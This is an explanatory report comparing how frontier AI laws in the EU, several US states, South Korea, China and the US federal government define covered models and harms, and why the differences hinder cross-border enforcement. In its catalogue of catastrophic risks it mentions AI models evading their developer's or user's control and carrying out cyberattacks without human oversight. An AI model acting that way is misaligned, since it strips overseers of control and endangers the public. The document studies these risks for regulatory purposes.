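# How differing legal definitions of dangerous AI hinder enforcement across borders

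## Why enforcement across borders depends on definitions

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out tasks for users. Lawmakers often call these frontier models, but each law that uses this term or a similar one sets its own test for it. Most of the rules took effect in 2025 or 2026, and each is the law of a single country, a single US state or the European Union. The companies that build the models sell them almost everywhere, so two or three governments may have jurisdiction over the same accident or attack, under laws that describe it differently.

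Suppose a company in country A trains a model, a data centre in country B runs it, and an attacker uses it to shut down hospitals in country C. Government A can question the company's staff, read its test records and fine it, because the people, the papers and the bank accounts are on its territory. Government B can order the data centre to preserve its logs of the attacker's requests or to stop running the model. The victims and the damaged machines are in country C, whose government can prosecute the attacker if it can catch them, and can bar the model from its own market. But government C cannot get the test records or the logs without help from A and B. Government A may not know that the hospitals went down, and government B has no reason to have the logs kept past their normal deletion date until somebody asks.

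### How developers build and supply a model

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights until the model's outputs are good enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes weights as the parameters that scale signals between a network's neurons. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

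Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many laws use it to decide which models they cover, because developers can estimate it before anyone tests the model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The correlation is imperfect, because a more efficient training method can produce a strong model with less compute.

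Most leading developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then log what users do, cut off a user or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer has no log of what an attacker does with a copy on their own machine. An order from government A to the company would achieve much less after an open-weight release.

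Lawmakers treat open releases unevenly. The EU AI Act frees models under open-source licences from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to leave lower-cost open models out of its voluntary review scheme.

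### Writing a rule and enforcing it

International law gives states wide latitude to make rules that apply to conduct abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe) but very little to carry them out there (jurisdiction to enforce). The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

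The EU AI Act binds providers outside the EU if they offer AI systems on the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU could write this rule without any other country's consent, but it would need American consent to send inspectors into a data centre in Oregon.

The EU can close its own market without help from other countries. Kyrychenko and colleagues imagine a US company that trains a model on a pirate website run from Ukraine, and they foresee that the company could not sell its services in the EU. Neither the US nor Ukraine would have to act. The specific restriction is in a voluntary code of practice, however, so they probably overstate how automatic the sanction would be. This leverage works on developers that want European customers or have money in Europe. A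 regulator has to ask foreign authorities for help when a developer has neither, or when only those authorities can compel the documents it needs.

### Criminal, civil and administrative enforcement

The type of case determines whom an authority asks for help abroad, and under what treaty. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove an offence, and the penalty may be prison. In a civil case, a government lawyer or an injured person sues for money or a court order. Under California's frontier AI law, for example, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. In an administrative case, an agency demands information and imposes the fine itself, and the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards. The European Commission gained such powers over AI models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can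 evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

Most arrangements governments have for helping each other enforce the law, such as extradition and mutual legal assistance treaties, are designed for criminal cases. Both often apply only if the conduct is a crime in the two countries involved. But courts commonly decline to collect another state's fines unless a treaty or statute requires them to.

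This matters because most duties on AI developers are not criminal. They require a company to publish a safety plan, report an incident or answer a regulator's letter. Criminal law applies mainly to the person who misuses the model. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. None of those laws depends on the definition of a frontier model. In the hospital case, then, countries can use established channels to cooperate against the attacker, whose offences are old ones. Few such channels exist for enforcing the developer's new duties, which depend on the new definitions.

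### The main regimes

These are the regimes that matter most for the rest of the subject, as they stood in early December 2026.

- European Union: the AI Act puts duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on models "with systemic risk", and the Commission can now enforce both. Separate rules for high-risk systems, which the Act regulates by use, start in December 2027 and August 2028, after a delay that Gao describes.
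- California: the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.
- New York: the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois: SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027 and, unlike the other two state laws, makes outside evaluation compulsory.
- United States, federal level: no frontier AI statute. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review before release.
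- South Korea: the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers both high-impact uses and models above an amount of training compute.
- China: no single AI statute. Several sets of binding rules apply, among them the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in China.
- United Kingdom: no frontier AI statute. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

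The American part of this list is the least settled. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance of passing anything before the November midterm elections.

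### A definition works as a gate

To enforce one of these laws, a regulator has to show, roughly, that the law's definitions cover the company as a developer, the model, and the event. If any one of these falls outside the definitions, the law does not apply, however bad the harm was.

A case can fail solely because the company involved does not count as the model's developer. The AI Act binds the "provider", which Kyrychenko and colleagues describe as the organisation that develops a model, or commissions it, and distributes it under its own brand. The California and New York laws bind only developers. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters, including a duty to know their customers. CSIS finds no comparable duties in the later state laws or the AI Act. The data centre in country B would therefore owe no frontier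 AI duty under any of these laws, and government B would have to rely on its general powers to obtain evidence.

A legal definition that excludes a company also hinders enforcement long before anyone asks for help. Suppose the company in country A earns too little to fall under A's law. It never had to file a safety plan with A's regulator, and it has no duty to report the hospital attack. When C asks for the plan, A's regulator may be willing to help but have no plan to send and no power to demand one.

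CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that they closely agree on what developers must do once a law applies: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. They disagree about who and what the law applies to. CSIS adds that such details have often delayed legislation. However, its evidence comes from the texts of the laws, which can't by themselves show that the same details delay actual investigations.

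Where one government will help another only if its own law covers the case too, the facts must pass both sets of gates. Take five models, numbered 1 to 5. Country A's law covers the set {1, 2, 3, 4} and country C's law covers {3, 4, 5}. The two can act together only on the overlap:

{1, 2, 3, 4} ∩ {3, 4, 5} = {3, 4}

Suppose models 3 and 4 each cause an incident. Model 3 leaks thousands of medical records, which only C's law counts as a reportable harm. Model 4 helps cause a hundred deaths, which both laws count. The two countries can therefore act jointly only on the second incident, even though each country's law covers most of the five models.

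Small disagreements add up. Suppose that at each of the three gates, 80% of the cases that pass under C's law would also pass under A's. If the gates were independent, only about 51% of C's cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would pass all of A's. In practice the gates are not independent, because rich companies tend to train the largest models, so the true loss is probably smaller than 49%.

A developer that sells in both countries, by contrast, has to obey each law wherever it applies, so its duties cover all five models in the union of the two sets. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain that one decision by an AI system can break several laws at once and draw a penalty under each. The same pair of laws can therefore give companies duties under every definition while governments can jointly enforce only what the definitions share.

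The overlap between definitions limits only the kinds of help that require the definitions to match. Officials may pass on a warning without checking whether the model counts as a frontier model under their own country's law, and country C can fine the developer without other countries' help if the developer has assets in C.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is a different threshold on the same scale. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the training compute that California requires. On compute alone, every model above California's threshold is therefore also above the EU's. About fifteen known models lay between the two thresholds in May 2026, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited by CSIS. Regulators on both sides can at least see where the gap is, and could close it by changing one threshold.

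Definitions that use different measures are harder to reconcile. California combines compute with the developer's revenue, a bill in Michigan counts money spent on compute, the US executive order measures a model's ability in cyber operations, and the EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. Each definition can therefore cover systems that another misses. A small company's cheap model might be good enough at finding security holes to meet a capability threshold, even though the company's revenue is far below a revenue threshold. Changing the revenue threshold would add or remove other companies regardless of how well their models can hack.

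Two laws may also cover the same model but different harms. The US state laws that CSIS examined target catastrophes, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, that cause dozens of deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. If a covered model ran a campaign to deceive European voters, the European Commission might have a strong case and California's attorney general might have none under SB 53, even if the developer were based in California.

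Lastly, one side may keep its test secret or have no test. Under Executive Order 14409, a classified benchmarking process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term. Developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency to find out. Foreign regulators are not allowed to see the American list of models, so they cannot work out how far it overlaps with their own.

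The United Kingdom has no statutory category of frontier model, so no model can fall under both a British category and a foreign one. Foreign regulators also don't have to guess at an undisclosed British threshold, and British officials can tell them openly that none exists.

Secrecy in the American scheme extends beyond the benchmark to the testing framework, which the White House finalised in August but did not publish, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it bars developers from sharing them with other governments. If it does, a foreign regulator could be refused a model even if it used the same definition as Washington.

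## Which models each law covers

Most of the tests start from training compute, and most of their thresholds come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but CSIS finds that its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills, and that EU negotiators also considered it when they drafted their rules for frontier models. A short-lived 2025 US export rule on model weights used the same threshold. The EU chose a lower one, 10^25 operations.

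### The EU's presumption and its power to designate

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission does not have to test the model first. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

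The provider can use the notification to try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the tier. The overlap with California's law is therefore not quite complete, since a model above 10^26 FLOP could in principle win an exemption from the EU tier and still be a frontier model in California.

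The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results on benchmarks, the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has wide business reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that meeting the EU's compute threshold is therefore sufficient for coverage but not necessary, whereas meeting the threshold in Biden's order was both.

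A lower threshold separates general-purpose models from other models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) falls just below that threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Only providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

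### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations that has broad training data, general outputs and many distinct uses, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The operation count is the only numerical test for the model, and it includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well.

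The requirement that a model be general-purpose excludes specialised models of any size. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Neither California nor New York adopted one, so a model that only designs proteins falls outside both statutes, even though both count help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's revenue threshold applies to developers rather than models. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* agrees, and notes that some provisions apply to every frontier developer. CSIS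 mistakenly makes revenue part of the test for which models SB 53 covers, but a start-up with no income that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations still has a frontier model and some duties.

New York's RAISE Act now works almost the same way as California's law. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, who passed the amendment in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the first version defined a large developer by compute, and that the amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

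Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and file a disclosure statement. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

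The same text leaves a gap in enforcement against small developers. Its main penalty clause lets the attorney general sue only *large* frontier developers for failing to publish a document or report an incident, and California's penalty clause has the same limit. The start-up with no income would break the law by concealing an incident, but neither attorney general could use these clauses to fine it because its revenue is below the threshold for a large developer.

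New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A French company's model would meet that condition if the company used it to serve customers in Manhattan.

Illinois SB 315 belongs to the same group. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's discussion of compute thresholds gives no separate figure for SB 315, though it describes another Illinois bill, H.B. 3506, that would have counted money spent on compute. California's two figures are a reasonable guess for Illinois, but a foreign regulator should check them against the statute.

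### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The decree adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. A model can therefore exceed the Korean threshold and count as a frontier model in California but still fall outside the Korean safety duties.

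China's rules on AI services contain no compute threshold, and the 2023 interim measures cover a service only if the public in China can use it. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules can cover a chatbot built on a tiny model but not a very large model that a company uses only in-house. Chinese officials therefore have no list of models above a compute threshold to compare with a Californian or European one.

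The United Kingdom has no legal test at all.

### Calculating the compute of one model

A standard approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

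Suppose Model X has 2 × 10^11 active parameters and the developer trains it on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly five times the EU's threshold and about half of California's. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Model X had 10^12 parameters in all, an outsider who used that total in the formula would get 2.4 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that California's law covered the model.

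The developer then uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. California and New York count reinforcement learning as well as initial training, so Model X is a frontier model in both states. A law that counted only the initial training would still exclude it.

| Rule | Model X at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Model X at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP |
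|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |
| South Korea's decree | Below the compute line | Covered if it also meets the other conditions |
| China's interim measures | Depends on who can use the service | Depends on who can use the service |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Depends on a classified cyber test | Depends on a classified cyber test |

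The developer may have duties before the model reaches the compute threshold. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started training and intends to use that much compute, so a company that planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning would qualify on the first day of training.

California's law doesn't settle whether all the compute used in reinforcement learning counts toward its threshold. Much of that compute goes to generating the model's attempts, and only part of it to changing the weights. If the attempts took three quarters of the 6 × 10^25 operations, a developer that left them out would report a total of 6.3 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold. The statutory words, "computing for" reinforcement learning, more naturally include the attempts.

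The EU and the states also measure compute differently. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. Under its guidelines, the Commission also accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure. For Model X, at about 1.08 × 10^26, that margin runs from about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls inside it, so California's attorney general could not prove that Model X is a frontier model from the estimate its developer filed in Brussels.

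The case is harder if two unrelated companies share the training. Company P does the initial training and publishes the weights, and Company Q does the reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so it meets New York's definition of a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has *itself* used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet that threshold. P used only 4.8 × 10^25 operations and Q used 6 × 10^25. Read literally, the law would leave a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would owe the duties. California's definition has the same wording. A court might avoid this result by crediting Q with P's initial training, which the counting rule includes in the model's total.

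EU law covers both companies. P's training compute is already above the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Model X, a third is 1.6 × 10^25, and Q used almost four times as much. After an accident, the Commission could question both companies and might find that neither had ever filed anything in California or New York.

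### Washington's classified test

Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others, according to the text in the Federal Register. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other approval.

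The agencies' 60-day deadline for setting up the scheme fell on 1 August. Two days later, the White House announced that the framework was final but gave neither the testing metrics nor a start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

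In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the benchmark. This might improve the benchmark, but it would do little to help foreign regulators, because the assessors would be American institutions with security clearances and the benchmark would remain classified.

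A foreign parliament could copy the 10^26 compute threshold into its own law. To copy the American cyber test, it would need the tasks, the scoring and the pass mark, all of which are secret. Even a leaked list of covered models would not be enough. If British testers learned that Washington had designated models P and Q but not R, they could set the pass mark on their own cyber test between the scores of Q and R. But the two tests could easily give different weight to different abilities. A new model that was good at finding flaws in banking software but poor at attacking power grids might then be classified differently in Britain and the United States, and neither government could tell the other exactly why.

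Washington could share the benchmark with close intelligence partners, but a foreign regulator would still struggle to use it. A company that appeals a fine usually has a right to see the case against it, and the regulator could not show the company a classified test. For now, the problem mainly affects information sharing, because the order creates no duties that a developer could break and therefore no American penalty that a foreign authority could help enforce.

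### How many models each line catches

Epoch AI estimates for May 2026, cited by CSIS, put about fifteen models between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's threshold of 10^26. Three more models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, were above 10^26 FLOP, and all three were released in 2025. By these estimates, the EU's presumption covered about eighteen models and California's definition covered three.

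The count is rough because leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch has to infer it from outside, and may have no estimate for a model it knows too little about.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point that day and noted that some models had used far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

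What the figure means legally depends on what Anthropic counted. If it covered only initial training, Anthropic would describe a model like Model X as "under 10^26" even though California would count it as over. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. That is close to California's rule, but it is unclear how Anthropic counts a new version built on an older model, whose original training run California would add to the total. It is also unclear whether Anthropic included the generation of synthetic data, as the EU would.

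The words "most" and "released" also limit what can be concluded from the statement. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment under the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting it. Under New York's definition, one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer, even if the model is unreleased, because the definition depends on training. Anthropic's revenue would then make it a large frontier developer.

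But the safety framework and incident reports have to cover only the developer's frontier models. If a Claude model below New York's compute threshold caused a disaster, the state's act would not require Anthropic to report it, even though the company had registered with the state and published a framework. In the EU, the same model would be in the systemic-risk tier if its training had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has not published a compute figure for each model, but McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so some presumably lie between the two thresholds.

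Together, the two sources suggest that California's threshold excludes many current frontier models. Epoch's list contained few models above it, and Anthropic has confirmed that it built some of its strongest systems below the threshold. The evidence about other companies is weaker. If, as McCandlish believes, Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, a larger share of the competitors' recent models may exceed 10^26.

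From 2027, foreign regulators will also be able to consult the list New York must publish of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company on the list has in effect acknowledged that it has a frontier model, but the act does not require its filing to give each model's compute.

### Is compute the right measure?

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that compute is a practical way to define which models a law covers. Officials can measure and verify it, companies know early whether the law will apply, and regulators do not have to prove how capable a model is. The paper notes that parameter count and dataset size share some of these advantages, but compute tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate.

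A regulator can also check compute against both the developer's declaration and the data centre's records, which is useful when the two are in different countries. Suppose the records show that 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40% of their peak for 56 days. They performed about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the 6ND estimate for the initial training of Model X. If the developer had declared a tenth of that, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the other operations were for. No comparable record exists for a capability score, so the regulator would need access to the model to run the tests itself.

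However, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a less reliable proxy as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26, which is California's threshold. Another gain of the same size would reduce the compute needed to 3.3 × 10^25, far below that threshold, and two more would bring it below the EU's as well. These inputs are a forum commenter's guesses, but the falling compute requirement is consistent with Anthropic's account that recent gains came largely from better algorithms.

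Distillation is a faster way to produce a capable model below the thresholds. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to write training data for a smaller "student". If Model X is the teacher and writes 10^12 tokens, this takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token. Training a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^24. Even under the EU's rule, which counts the operations used to generate the data but not the 10^26 used to train the teacher, the total is 1.6 × 10^24, well below 10^25. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it may keep enough of a dangerous skill to matter.

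A May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. It would have covered more models over time as training became more efficient. After pressure from industry, legislators dropped the performance clause and required a training cost above $100 million in addition to the compute threshold. The law would then have covered fewer models each year as computing grew cheaper.

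An earlier version of New York's act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature removed that clause. CSIS links the clause to alarm about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of $6 million, and argues that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made with other techniques. Michigan's pending bill sets its spending thresholds at over $5 million on the model and over $100 million on all the developer's models within twelve months.

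Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on it. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a loss threshold would cover some efficient models that a FLOP threshold misses. But it wouldn't reflect reinforcement learning, so Model X's loss would be the same before and after the 6 × 10^25 operations that took it over California's threshold. Kaplan names three drawbacks of basing limits on loss, and developers seldom publish their models' loss figures.

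The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case designation is the most complete approach so far. The threshold provides an early, checkable presumption that a model is covered, and designation can reach models below it that were distilled from larger ones or trained more efficiently. But designation rests on the Commission's judgment about a single model, and governments that use only a compute threshold cannot make an equivalent judgment. If the Commission designated a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, California and New York could not treat it as a frontier model, even if they agreed with the reasoning.

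### Who can move each line

The thresholds are also likely to change at different speeds. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. South Korea's government can amend its own decree. The NSA can change the American cyber threshold at any time, and outsiders may never learn of the change.

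In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027, taking account of similar thresholds in international standards. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes this advisory role as offering guidance on redefining the law's scope. A draft of SB 53 would also have had the attorney general report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but legislators dropped the provision.

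New York's new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and from 2028 its annual report may recommend changes to the law. The office probably can't use a rule to change which models the act covers, because a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute.

Pressure for a lower compute threshold is growing in the United States. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. The company expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. Governor Newsom's office is also working on stricter duties. On 18 November it announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

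If California's legislature adopted 10^25, the two best-known thresholds, California's and the EU's, would match for the first time, though they might not match for long. CSIS suggests that a threshold could just as reasonably rise to 10^27 if models at 10^26 go for months without serious incidents. The Commission could raise its threshold while California's stayed fixed in statute. California would then cover models that the EU had released from its heavier duties, unless the Commission designated them individually.

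## What counts as a dangerous capability or a high-risk use

Regulators can use training compute to estimate how large a model is, but not to identify the harm a law is meant to prevent. Lawmakers have two kinds of danger in mind. One comes from what a model can do, such as finding a way into a hospital's network, and the other from what people use a system for, such as deciding which job applicants to interview. The EU AI Act uses the word "risk" for both, although a system can pose a great deal of one danger and almost none of the other.

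### Danger from a use and danger from a capability

Suppose a small company sells a program that uses a one-billion-parameter model to rank job applicants. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers parts of education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. The company will have to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. The Act exempts some listed tools that only perform a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people, and a program that ranks applicants by their work history almost certainly does.

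California's and New York's frontier laws don't cover this program because its model is far too small. If the company rebuilt the program on a frontier model and it unfairly rejected ten thousand people, the laws would cover the model but not the harm, because neither treats discrimination as a catastrophe.

A large general-purpose model that can break into well-defended networks is a frontier model in California if its training used enough compute, and it falls in the EU's systemic-risk tier. But it is not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, because Annex III has no entry for attacking computers. If a customer builds a hiring tool on the model, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the model's developer keeps the duties it already had.

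South Korea regulates both dangerous capabilities and high-risk uses in one statute. Its AI Basic Act defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, public services and schools. A business must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. The Act also sets separate safety duties based on compute.

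| Rule | Applicant-ranking program on a small model | Very large model that can attack networks |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Covered once the duties start | Only if someone puts it to a listed use |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Not covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered above 10^26 operations |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Covered | Only if someone uses it in a listed area |
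| South Korea, compute-based duties | Not covered | Covered if it also meets the other conditions |

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, grades a system's risk on a single scale based on where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A third version followed in September 2026. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, so a grade under it doesn't establish a breach of law that a foreign authority could act on.

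The EU and South Korea agree that hiring tools need special rules, and their definitions match closely enough, but the different start dates hinder enforcement. Korea's rules have applied since January 2026. EU legislators postponed the duties for Annex III uses, which include hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. If a Korean applicant complained today about a tool made in Germany, Korean officials could ask German authorities for the supplier's risk file, but the AI Act doesn't require the supplier to compile one until December 2027. German authorities could still use data protection or discrimination law.

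### The harms each law names

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome and by what the model does. The outcome must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
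- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The other state laws are similar. According to CSIS, the loss-of-control item originated in SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws and a Massachusetts bill then adopted it. They also adopted SB 53's figure of 50 deaths, in place of the 100 in earlier bills.

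Some very harmful attacks don't meet this definition. If a criminal used a model to extort $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but each extortion would be far below the threshold. California would have to argue that the whole campaign was a single incident.

The human oversight condition matters more. In the hospital case, an attacker who chooses the targets and approves each step is arguably providing meaningful oversight, even though the purpose is criminal. The attack might then fall outside the definition even if sixty patients died. If the attacker instead typed one instruction and left the model to do the rest, the case would come much closer to meeting the definition. No such condition applies to weapons, where giving a person expert help is enough.

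The AI Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale, including through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no casualty figure. The voluntary Code of Practice names cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as systemic risks, and its signatories must also look for others. The evaluation group METR (2025) based its template for company frameworks mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The template has the developer assess the four named risks and then any others specific to the model.

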